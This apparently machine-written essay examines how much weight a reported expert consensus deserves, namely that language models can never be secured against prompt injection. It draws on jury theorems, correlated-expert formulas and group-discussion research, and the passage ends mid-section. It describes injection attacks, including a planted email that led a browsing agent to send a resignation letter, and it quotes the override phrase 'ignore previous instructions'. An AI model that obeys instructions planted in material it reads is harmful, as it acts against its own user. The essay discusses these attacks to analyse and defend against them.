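# How much weight to give expert consensus that an AI security problem is unfixable

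## The claim that language models can never be secured, and the meeting behind it

In November 2025 a group of computer security researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, and reportedly agreed that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, "will always be vulnerable to determined adversaries". This account comes from *Inside the AI security conclave*, an article by Tim Van hamme, who attended the meeting. It appeared about a week later on the website of Blue41, a company that sells software for monitoring AI applications, where Van hamme is co-founder and chief technology officer. He called the consensus "clear" and described prompt injection, a common attack on these models, as "a fundamental characteristic of how LLMs process text" rather than a problem awaiting a solution.

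The claim that language models can never be secured is a consensus claim, meaning a public statement that a group of experts agrees on something, whether or not anyone measured the agreement. People who cannot check the technical argument themselves have to rely on such claims. This one bears on practical decisions, such as whether a company should let a model read its email or whether a researcher should spend years trying to make models resist attack. If the strongest reading of the claim is true, that research will never produce a secure model, but if the claim means only that nobody has found a defence yet, it is a reason to start looking for one.

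### The seminar

Dagstuhl Seminar 25461, "Security and Privacy of Large Language Models", ran from 9 to 14 November 2025. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl Seminars*, the centre's seminars are by invitation only, last three or five days, and have about 25 or about 40 participants. Nobody has to submit a paper or give a talk, and the centre encourages people to bring unfinished work. This seminar's web page, *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, lists 40 participants, most from universities and research institutes and the rest from companies including Microsoft, IBM, Apple, Cisco and Qualcomm.

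Whether language models can be secured was only one of several topics at the meeting, which had ten talks over three days. Ilia Shumailov, of the company AI Sequrity, gave the first talk, "Is AI Security Doomed?", and Eric Wong of the University of Pennsylvania spoke the next morning on "Impossibility Results in AI Safety". Other speakers covered phishing emails, malware detection, manipulation on social media and the safety of models in languages other than English.

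The participants also split into six working groups, on the certification of AI systems, the manipulation of people by LLMs, privacy, the use of LLMs in peer review, benchmarks, and the attack surface of AI applications, meaning all the points where an attacker can get at them. Van hamme was in the attack surface group. Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues collected the groups' conclusions in the seminar's official report, *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*.

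The timetable Schloss Dagstuhl published in advance set aside five hours for group work and two hours on the Friday for an informal discussion of where LLM security research should go. It included one survey, to pick the six most important open problems, but no vote on whether language models can ever be secure.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text planted in material an AI system reads, which the system then follows as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise an email about an office picnic, and the sender has written near the bottom that any assistant summarising the message should reply only with a lemonade recipe. A human secretary would find the line odd and carry on with the summary, but an LLM may well produce the recipe.

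An attack can do more harm when the assistant has more powers. OpenAI sells a browser, Atlas, in which a model can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack by another model, which the company had trained for the purpose. The attacking model planted an email in the user's inbox with an instruction to send the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its text as a genuine instruction, and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

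The name is an analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language in which a program sends commands to a database. A vulnerable website builds its command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, producing a command such as "find the account where the name is 'tom'". A visitor who types `tom' or '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a second condition. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the database returns every account. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the developer defines the command first and passes in the visitor's text separately. The database then looks for a customer whose name is the entire string and finds none. With queries written this way, according to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, the database distinguishes code from data whatever the visitor types.

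Nobody can fix an LLM like that, because it has no separate channel for commands. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues from this difference that it is "very possible" no one will ever stop prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries stop SQL injection. He prefers to compare the LLM to a confused deputy, the security term for a trusted program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers an LLM "inherently confusable".

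Developers try to mark the boundary by wrapping each stretch of text in tags that show whether it came from the user, the model or an outside tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined how models process those tags. The researchers placed ordinary web text inside different tags, kept everything else the same, and built probes that detect from the model's internal activity which role it assigns to a passage. They found that tags and writing style affect much the same internal features, and that when the two conflict, the assigned role follows the style. An email written like a user's request can therefore register as one, even inside a tag that marks it as outside material. The researchers conclude, in a passage Schneier (2026) quotes in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, that defence will stay a game of whack-a-mole "unless LLMs achieve genuine role perception".

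A jailbreak is a different attack, in which a user's input gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, complained that people often confuse the two (Willison, 2024). His test, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is that an attack is not prompt injection unless someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually the victim in a prompt injection. Jailbreaking is also common. Kathrin Grosse of IBM Research told the seminar that about a third of end users admitted to having done it, out of play and curiosity.

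The distinction matters for the Dagstuhl claim because a fix for one attack may not stop the other. A model that could reliably distinguish its user's words from the words in an email would be immune to the lemonade trick but still open to jailbreaks, since the person typing a jailbreak is the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. A model that never produced forbidden content could still be tricked into sending a resignation letter, because such a letter isn't forbidden content. "Vulnerable" covers both problems, and one may turn out to be fixable even if the other is not.

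The claim's other important word is "determined". Security researchers distinguish a fixed list of known attacks from an adaptive attack, which someone designs or adjusts with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. A defence that does well against the list may do badly against an attacker who keeps adapting. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" stops attacks that use those words, but an attacker who knows about the filter can reword them, and David C points out that there are infinitely many ways to do so. In experiments by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which Willison (2025) described in *Prompt injection*, one attacking model had 32 sessions of five rounds each to try an attack on the defended system, look at the output and try again.

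### Four senses of "unfixable"

An expert who calls a security problem unfixable can mean at least four things, and they call for very different evidence.

The strongest is *impossible in principle*, meaning that no system of any design could have the required property. Alan Turing proved a result of this kind in 1936, when he showed that no computer program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a similar theorem about AI. Its scientist Apostol Vassilev proved that no finite set of guardrails, the constraints developers put on a model's behaviour, is robust against every adversarial prompt.

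*Impossible in the present design* is the narrower claim that no system built like today's language models could have the property. For example, a website that pastes visitors' text straight into its database commands cannot be safe, but a website that uses parameterised queries avoids the fault. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan limited their claim to the present design in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted three weeks before the seminar. They wrote that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs" because no mechanism exists to mark which tokens carry which privileges. A model built with such a mechanism would fall outside their claim, so it would not refute it.

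A problem is *never complete* when defenders can reduce the risk, perhaps greatly, but not to zero. The claim "Some scam emails will always get past the filter" is true in this sense. It would be false if it meant that filters of the present design cannot do their job, since their job is to keep email usable and they mostly do. OpenAI makes the same comparison, writing that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but that it expects to keep reducing the real-world risk.

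*No known method* is the weakest sense, meaning that nobody now knows how to fix the problem, though someone might later. In 1990 nobody knew how to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that equations of a certain form have no whole-number solutions for any exponent above two. Mathematicians had proved it for many exponents, one batch at a time. Andrew Wiles published a proof for all of them in 1995, so it would have been wrong to infer from the earlier progress that mathematicians would never finish. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, used this sense in October 2025 when he called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem" in a post that Willison reproduced. OpenAI's comparison with scams, a stronger statement, came two months later.

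How these senses rank depends on what counts as a fix. "Never complete" is itself an impossibility claim if a fix means that no attack ever succeeds. But if a fix only has to make attacks cost more than they bring in, a problem can be "never complete" and still be fixed for most purposes. Vassilev's theorem rules out the first kind of fix, because it shows that no system can be robust against every possible prompt. His goal for defenders is closer to the second kind. He wants new attacks to take so many resources to find that attackers run out, and he thinks defenders can harden systems a good deal toward that goal.

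The sentence from Dagstuhl can be read in several of the senses. Next to Van hamme's remark about how LLMs process text, it looks like a claim about the present design, which wouldn't apply to a future system that kept instructions separate from data. If the emphasis is on "determined", it is closer to "never complete", meaning that most attackers fail but a patient one eventually gets through. If the emphasis is on "always", and "LLM" covers anything that accepts instructions in ordinary language, it becomes a claim of impossibility in principle.

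"No known method" does not strictly fit in a sentence that also says "always", but it may be the part that participants found easiest to accept. The talk abstracts in Günnemann and colleagues offer plenty of support for that part. Shumailov wrote that effective and deployable defences against prompt injection are still "limited". Giovanni Cherubin of Microsoft Research judged that a theoretical understanding of LLMs as rich as the one researchers have of older machine learning seems out of reach "for the foreseeable future", which is a weaker claim than "always". Forty people could hold four different views on whether the problem is fixable and still agree to the same sentence.

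The sentence also doesn't cover everything that people build with a model, and an application could keep the damage small even if its model stayed vulnerable forever. David C is pessimistic about LLMs, but he recommends putting ordinary, predictable code around them to limit what they can do. He passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant under this rule could still fall for the lemonade trick, but a stranger's email could not make it send a resignation letter, since strangers have no right to send letters in the user's name. Van hamme likewise wants companies to shift their attention from the model to the whole application.

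### From the invitation list to the reader

"Always" also implies a probability close to 100 per cent. People who state probabilities are usually judged on calibration, which is how closely their probabilities match how often the events occur. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Nobody can score a single "always" that way. Another year of successful attacks would be consistent with the claim, but also with a fix being three years away. The nearest substitute is to collect many past statements that something could never be done and count how many have held up.

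A consensus claim goes through four stages between what the experts know and what a reader ends up believing: invitation, discussion, reporting and the reader's own judgement. At Dagstuhl, the organisers draw up a list of people to invite, and anyone left off it has no part in the consensus. The centre's Scientific Directorate reviews the list, then Schloss Dagstuhl makes the final decision and sends the invitations. Organisers may not invite anyone themselves, even informally.

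Discussion can change minds for good reasons, such as a proof, or for poor ones, such as a confident speaker going first. Someone must then put the result into words, which Blue41 did twice. In the summary on its *Resource hub*, the "clear consensus" is a recommendation rather than a prediction: AI security must move beyond filtering inputs and outputs to defending whole systems. The official report does not contain the sentence about determined adversaries.

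Readers usually have only the published sentence to go on. Its value as evidence depends on how much more likely it was to appear if LLMs really can't be secured than if they can. A group of specialists who had studied the problem for years would be more likely to agree on the claim if it were true. But a company whose product watches for attacks that get past other defences had a reason to publish it either way.

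## Who was invited, and how many independent opinions that makes

According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl Proposals*, organisers submit their invitation list when they apply to hold a seminar, often more than a year in advance. Two to four researchers apply together. For a seminar of about 40 people, they list 60 names, including their own, because only about half of invitees accept, and they may add up to 30 reserves. When someone declines, according to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Information for Organizers*, the organisers should try to suggest a replacement with similar expertise.

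Schloss Dagstuhl's reviewers check whether the list is balanced by gender, country and experience. They also want a mix of theory and practice, "consideration of all groups working in a subject area", and normally no more than three people from one place or research group. The criteria don't include balance of opinion on the seminar's main question. Organisers also can't list people they have never heard of. The centre partly corrects for this by reserving a few places for junior researchers who apply on their own initiative, and it encourages organisers to prefer applicants from outside the community's network.

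The invitees then select themselves by accepting or declining. Every invitation includes a one-page description of the seminar, and Schloss Dagstuhl tells organisers that this text often plays a major role in whether people accept. A week discussing the security of LLMs will appeal most to people who already work on it, and someone who thinks the problem is easy or dull will probably decline.

Suppose the 60 invitees are split evenly between pessimists and optimists about securing LLMs, and two thirds of the pessimists accept but only one third of the optimists do. Then 20 pessimists and 10 optimists attend, which turns an even split into a two-to-one majority. The bias could also favor optimists, since researchers convinced that a problem is hopeless have good reason to work on something else. It is hard to tell which happened in November 2025, because the official report lists who attended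 but not who declined.

### Who came

Günnemann and colleagues list 40 participants, of whom 30 worked in Europe, seven in North America, and one each in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Australia. None worked at an institution in China. All four organisers worked at European institutions, although Schloss Dagstuhl's rule of thumb is that an organising team should cover at least two of three regions: Europe, America, and Asia plus the rest of the world.

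Eighteen of the 40 participants shared an employer with at least one other. CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, and the Belgian university KU Leuven had three participants each, and six other employers had two each. Van hamme, who published the consensus claim, and Vera Rimmer, one of the organisers, are both listed under KU Leuven. These overlaps aren't improper, but colleagues tend to read the same papers, so their opinions may be less independent.

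Nine participants worked for companies, but none for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, which build many of the most widely used LLMs. The organisers may have tried to get people from these companies to attend, since Schloss Dagstuhl warns that industry researchers are hard to persuade to come for a whole week. Their staff could have described how well attacks worked against models and defences that outsiders have never seen. They might not have changed the conclusion, though, since OpenAI wrote a month later that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

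The list gives employers, not fields, so the working groups are a better guide to who was thinking about the claim's subject that week. Each participant joined one group. Fourteen chose either the attack surface of AI applications or benchmarks, the two topics closest to the claim. Sixteen chose the manipulation of people or the use of LLMs in peer review, six chose privacy and four chose certification. Some people in the other groups also knew the subject well. Cherubin, who lectured on the limits of existing defences against prompt injection, was in the privacy group, and Wong, who lectured on impossibility results, was in the certification group. Still, "forty experts agree" probably overstates how many had studied this question closely.

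### Condorcet's theorem and common causes

The best-known argument for counting heads is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than one half. The voters are also independent: whichever answer is correct, learning that one voter got it wrong tells you nothing about whether another did. Condorcet showed that a majority of such voters is more likely to be right than any one of them, and that its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number *n* of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

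P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 per cent of the time, a majority of 41 about 90 per cent, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

This improvement depends entirely on the voters being independent. If 40 of the 41 voters copy the first, the majority is right exactly when the first voter is, which is 60 per cent of the time.

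Voters who never copy each other can still depend on a common cause, such as a textbook they all learned from. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, proved a version of the theorem that allows for this. They assume independence only among people facing the same problem with the same shared evidence and circumstances, and they accept that on some problems the evidence will mislead most people. Suppose that on four problems out of five the evidence is good and each expert has a 70 per cent chance of being right, while on the fifth the evidence is misleading and the chance is 30 per cent. One expert is right 62 per cent of the time overall. The majority of a very large group is right 80 per cent of the time, and adding more people cannot raise it above that, because a larger group is more likely to be wrong on the misleading problems. They conclude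 that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, describe a "fundamental tension" between Condorcet's two assumptions, that voters are independent and that they are competent. Voters look independent once you account for everything they share, but then you can't assume they are competent on every problem, because what they share may mislead them. A field faces a question like whether LLMs can be secured only once, so a reader has to judge whether what the experts share is misleading them in this case, and the size of the majority doesn't help much with that.

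### Forty experts as two, three or eight

Condorcet's theorem is about votes. For numerical estimates, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives a formula for how much information a group loses when its members tend to make the same mistakes. The formula gives the effective number of experts, which is the number of fully independent experts who would provide as much information as the correlated group.

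Suppose *n* experts each estimate some quantity, such as how many attempts an attacker will need to get past a certain defence. Each expert's error has the same variance σ², a measure of how far off the estimates typically are. Every pair of experts has the same correlation *r* between their errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of the error in the group's average is then

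(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

For *m* independent experts it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but leaves the part that everybody has in common. For 40 experts, even a modest correlation is expensive:

| Correlation between errors (r) | 10 experts | 40 experts | 400 experts | Ceiling (1/r) |
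|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 400 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

As *n* grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of experts is worth more than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler called such upper limits "remarkably low".

No real group has exactly equal correlations, but Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) proved in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* that the same variance formula holds for any pattern of correlations if one averages over all possible groups of a given size. *r* is then the average covariance between two experts' errors divided by the average variance of one expert's errors.

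They also measured *r* in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has had about 40 participants since 1990, a similar number to the seminar. In data from 1968 to 2023, they estimated correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for forecasts of economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. By the formula, 40 growth forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and 40 inflation forecasters are worth 1.5 to 1.7. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first few people. For inflation at the shortest horizon, averaging five forecasters cut the mean squared error to 66 per cent of a single forecaster's, and averaging fifteen cut it only to 61 per cent.

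Experts in other fields also make similar judgements. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. They attribute this similarity to shared training, shared methods and, above all in their model, overlapping information. These figures can't go straight into the table because they compare the experts' judgements rather than their errors. Two experts who are always right agree perfectly but share no errors.

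Broomell and Budescu also restate Hogarth's 1978 result that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation can be worth more than adding the most accurate individual available. By the formula above, 40 experts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.95 independent ones, and another thousand of the same kind would bring the total to just under 2. One equally accurate outsider whose errors were uncorrelated with theirs would bring it to 2.95, provided that the reader gave the outsider about a third of the total weight instead of an equal share among 41. Someone from a laboratory with its own unpublished attack results, or someone building a different kind of model, might come close to that independence.

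Nobody has measured the correlation for the people at Dagstuhl. That would require their answers to many questions in the field whose correct answers later became known. There is some evidence that the correlation was well above zero. Nicholas Carlini, who was not at the seminar, is an author of four of the eleven works cited in the benchmark group's report. The group noticed a similar problem in existing security benchmarks, where many test cases succeeded or failed together, so it recommended replacing those cases with a smaller representative set.

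The formula also treats the experts as estimating a quantity, while the Dagstuhl sentence is a flat statement that something will always be so, so the effective number is only a rough guide here. If the correlation was between 0.1 and 0.5, the forty participants were worth between about eight independent experts (at 0.1) and about two (at 0.5).

### Followers, copyists and critics

Philosophers have argued about the same problem without assuming that anyone can measure a correlation. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more from hearing it from a thousand followers, even though each follower is as reliable as the guru.

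Goldman proves the point with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an expert, X, would accept a certain claim 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. X's acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 4. When a second expert, Y, accepts the claim as well, the ratio for the two together is 4 multiplied by

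P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false).

If Y is a blind follower, both probabilities are 1 and the total stays at 4. It also stays at 4 if Y goes along with X 80 per cent of the time regardless of the truth. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement raises the total only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. If those probabilities were 90 and 60 per cent, the total would rise to 6. A fully independent Y who was as reliable as X would raise it to 16.

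Y's opinion can still count if Y has listened to X's argument, looked for objections that X missed, and agreed only after finding answers to them. Goldman thinks it may often be reasonable to presume at least this much independence among scientists, since they are supposed to criticise each other. That supports the Dagstuhl claim, because security researchers make careers out of breaking each other's work, so the forty of them are not like followers repeating a guru's opinion.

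David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle behind Goldman's guru example is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. He gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. He traces what is true in the principle to what economists call information cascades, in which people state their views in turn and each can hear the earlier ones. If the first two researchers say that a defence is broken, a third whose own test suggested otherwise may sensibly defer to them. Everyone afterwards hears three opinions, but the third adds no new information, and the result of the third researcher's test is lost.

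Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that even someone who relies entirely on another person can add evidence. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) explains her argument with a logic exam. You don't know an answer, but you can see that Anna has written one thing and that Beth and Chad have written the opposite. You also saw Chad copy from Beth. If Chad checked Beth's answer before copying it, it is more likely to be right than an answer nobody checked. If he checked only that Beth was good at logic, you have still learned that someone else judged her reliable. Chad adds nothing only if he copied without thinking. Lackey argues that he was then reasoning less well than Anna and Beth, so you can discount his answer for that reason, without a special rule about dependence.

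Barnett replies with an example in which everyone reasons well. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, and millions of other people judge by how it struts. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because only two methods were used and one of them has failed. Although nobody copied anyone else, the millions provide no more evidence than one of them would, because they all used the same method.

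His own test for dependence is whether you could have predicted one person's opinion from another's. If you could have predicted it with certainty, the two opinions count as only one. This seems to be the best test to apply to a closed meeting. Someone who knew the published work of one or two participants in October 2025 could probably have guessed that most of the others would call today's defences against prompt injection inadequate. It would have been harder to guess how many would say that no defence will ever work, so their separate answers to that question would have been more informative.

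### Shared evidence and shared error

Experts who agree because they have seen the same evidence have done nothing wrong. Suppose two doctors have each treated ten patients with a new drug, eight of whom are the same people, and both honestly report that the drug works. The drug may well work, but the doctors have treated only 12 patients between them, so a reader who treats their reports as separate counts eight people twice. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, analysed this kind of dependence, where experts' opinions overlap because their information does. If the laboratory that tested all 12 patients had a faulty instrument, however, both doctors would be wrong for the same reason, and consulting a third doctor who used the same laboratory would not help.

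You can't tell from a correlation between errors which of these has happened. Some of the correlation between economic forecasters' errors must come from events that hardly anyone could have foreseen, such as the 2020 pandemic, rather than from bad reasoning.

In LLM security, the main shared evidence is the long series of defences that researchers proposed and other researchers then broke. Forty people who know this history are right to take it seriously, but a reader should count it as one piece of evidence, not forty. They could all draw the same wrong conclusion from it, for instance that defences built into a different kind of model will fail because defences built around today's models have failed. The published record could also be skewed. If a broken defence is easier to publish than one that survived, everyone who relies on the literature will be too pessimistic in the same way.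 The benchmark group at Dagstuhl worried about the opposite error, that developers may train new models on the test scenarios and so make the models look more secure than they are.

### When everyone agrees

Complete agreement can even count against a conclusion. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, modelled this for police identity parades, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit out of a line of people. Based on an experiment with staged crimes, they put the chance that a witness picks a guilty suspect at 52 per cent, and an innocent one at about 13 per cent. They assumed that one parade in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. In a biased parade, each witness picks the suspect 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

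Suppose that before the parade the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent. If three witnesses all pick the suspect, the probability of guilt rises to about 94 per cent, its maximum. With ten unanimous witnesses it falls to about 59 per cent, and with twenty to almost exactly 50. In a fair parade, ten witnesses out of ten would pick even a guilty suspect only about once in 700 times, but in a biased parade they would do it about a third of the time. After ten unanimous picks, bias is therefore the more likely explanation, even though biased parades are rare, and picks in a biased parade are not evidence of guilt.

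Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges. If all 23 found the defendant guilty, the defendant went free. In their model of such a court, excluding unanimous verdicts considerably reduces the risk of convicting an innocent person.

The paradox arises only when honest individual judgement is unreliable enough that unanimity would be surprising. If witnesses nearly always recognised a culprit, we would expect all ten to agree in a fair parade. Mathematicians judging a short proof are similarly reliable, so their agreement is unsurprising. People predicting what nobody will ever manage to build are probably closer to the unreliable witnesses in the paradox. The size of the fall in confidence also depends on the assumption that a biased parade carries no information. If biased witnesses were still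 slightly more likely to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one, confidence would dip and then slowly recover as more witnesses agreed.

Van hamme called the consensus at Dagstuhl "clear", which does not necessarily mean unanimous, and he gave no count. If he had reported that 33 of the 40 agreed and explained why the other seven did not, the claim might have been more convincing than if all 40 had agreed, because readers would have known that the people in the room could reach different conclusions.

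## What discussion in a closed group does to expert opinion

The researchers at Dagstuhl had much of their evidence in common before they arrived, and then spent most of a week talking to each other. Discussion can make people's opinions more accurate, because they learn things they didn't know, or it can just make their opinions more alike. An outsider can't easily tell which has happened, because both increase agreement.

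### Groupthink

The best-known account of how discussion goes wrong is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis described in a 1972 book. Janis studied American policy disasters, including the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with two decisions he thought the government had made well, the Marshall Plan and the naval blockade during the Cuban missile crisis. He concluded that in the disasters, the president's advisers had cared more about agreeing than about examining the plan.

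*Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) lists the conditions that Janis thought would produce groupthink. The group is close-knit, has little contact with outside experts, and doesn't search thoroughly for alternatives. Its leader pushes a preferred plan, and its members are under stress and see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's. Janis expected members of such a group to believe they could not fail and were morally in the right. They would explain away warnings, stereotype their opponents and keep their doubts to themselves. Some would act as "mindguards" and shield the group from unwelcome information.

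The theory of groupthink became famous long before anyone had tested it properly. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years. These studies rarely found the full pattern, and few experiments produced the bad decisions the theory predicts.

*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed 11 laboratory studies and found little support for Janis's view that cohesion is the most important condition for groupthink. In one of the studies (Leana, 1985), members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups, the opposite of what Janis predicted. The evidence about leaders was more consistent. Groups with directive leaders tended to mention fewer facts and consider fewer solutions, and in Leana's experiment they usually went along with a leader who announced a preferred solution early. However, their members privately agreed with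 that solution less than members of other groups did with theirs.

Esser describes McCauley's reanalysis of Janis's groupthink cases. McCauley concluded that in two of six decisions, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, advisers had gone along with the majority in public without accepting its view in private. Someone who sat in on those meetings could have honestly reported a consensus that the advisers did not all share.

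The psychologist Robert Baron argued in 2005 that the symptoms of groupthink are common even in groups that don't meet Janis's conditions. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011), a review of the research, covers his argument. If Baron is right, that would explain why experimenters who varied the conditions found so little difference. It would also make the theory less useful for judging a particular meeting, because people might have kept quiet even without stress or a domineering leader. The evidence is much stronger for some of the narrower processes that other researchers have studied.

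### Hidden profiles

Group discussion should help most when each person knows something the others don't. Psychologists test this with a hidden profile, a problem in which the group has enough information to find the best answer, but each member's share points to a worse one. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two job candidates. Candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, and candidate B has three good and six bad. Each judge knows all three of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and all three of B's good points but only two of the bad ones. All three judges therefore prefer B, and they will discover their mistake only if they tell each other what they know.

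*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the first well-known experiment of this kind. Groups of four students chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each. When every student read all the information, 83 per cent of the 18 groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. Each group still had everything it needed between its members, and the experimenters had warned them that the others might know things they did not. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose A.

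Discussion rarely overturned the view most members started with. All seven groups that chose A despite the divided information had at least two members who preferred A before anyone spoke. Stasser and Titus had expected members to share more if they began by disagreeing, so they gave some groups information that split them between B and C, but this didn't help. Students in the groups with divided information remembered more of the winning candidate's good points after the discussion than before it, although most had already read those points.

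Probability explains part of this. Suppose everyone at a 40-person meeting has a 5 per cent chance of bringing up any particular fact they know. A fact that only one person knows has a 5 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact that all 40 know has an 87 per cent chance. According to Stasser and Titus, people also tend to mention facts that support the view they already hold, because they expect to argue for their own side.

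Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different pieces of the information than when everyone had all of it. Larger groups also spent a greater proportion of their discussion on what everyone already knew.

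*Beyond group level* used two experiments to separate errors in group discussion from errors in each member's own thinking. It estimated that almost half of groups would still fail even if members shared all the relevant information, because people judge new facts in light of the option they first preferred.

Specialists have the same tendency. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave teams of three physicians two made-up medical cases. All three physicians received some of the information, and the rest was divided among them. They were more likely to mention what they all knew, and they mentioned it earlier. Their diagnoses improved when they pooled information that only one of them had, but not when they pooled what they all knew.

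On whether anyone can secure LLMs, the shared information is the published history of broken defences. The unshared information might be an unpublished defence that has so far survived attack, or one engineer's experience with a different kind of model. Facts like these could change the group's mind, but they are the least likely to come up in conversation. Unlike the student groups, a research seminar gives some people a slot to present their own work. But this one had ten talks for 40 participants, so most of them had to share their work at some other time.

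### Polarisation

After a discussion, groups often hold a more extreme version of the opinion most members started with. Psychologists call this group polarisation. In an experiment published in 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French students to discuss President de Gaulle, whom they already liked, and Americans, whom they rather disliked. After talking, the students liked de Gaulle more and Americans less.

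One explanation is that people hear new arguments for the side they already favour. Burnstein and Vinokur proposed this theory, and Stasser and Titus illustrate it with three people choosing between options A and B. There are seven reasons for A and four for B, all equally good. All three people know the four reasons for B and the same four reasons for A, and each also knows one reason for A that the other two don't. Each therefore starts with five reasons against four, a weak preference for A. If they tell each other everything, they all end with seven against four.

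These three people are right to become more confident, since they have learned something. But discussion misleads people when the arguments they hear are not a fair sample of the arguments that exist. If two thirds of the people at a meeting are pessimists because more of the optimists declined the invitation, participants will probably hear more new arguments for pessimism than for optimism. Even those who weigh each argument fairly will then leave more pessimistic than they should be.

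This could affect which of the four senses of "unfixable" a group ends up endorsing. Researchers who arrive thinking that nobody knows how to stop prompt injection might leave with the more extreme view that nobody ever will. That change could be an effect of group discussion, or someone might have shown them a good argument for the new view. Finding out which would require a record of what each participant believed beforehand and which arguments changed their minds.

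### Who speaks first

The order in which experts speak can affect a group's conclusion even if everyone is honest and reasons well, because later speakers may defer to earlier ones. This is called an information cascade, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published a formal theory of it in 1992.

Suppose researchers take turns saying whether a certain type of defence can ever work. Yes and no are equally likely to be right, and each researcher has privately run a test that gives the correct answer 70 per cent of the time. The first researcher's test says no, so she says no. The second researcher's test also says no, and he agrees with her. The third researcher's test says yes, but she has already heard two noes. Her own result cancels out only one of them, so "no" is still 70 per cent likely to be right, and she sensibly says no.

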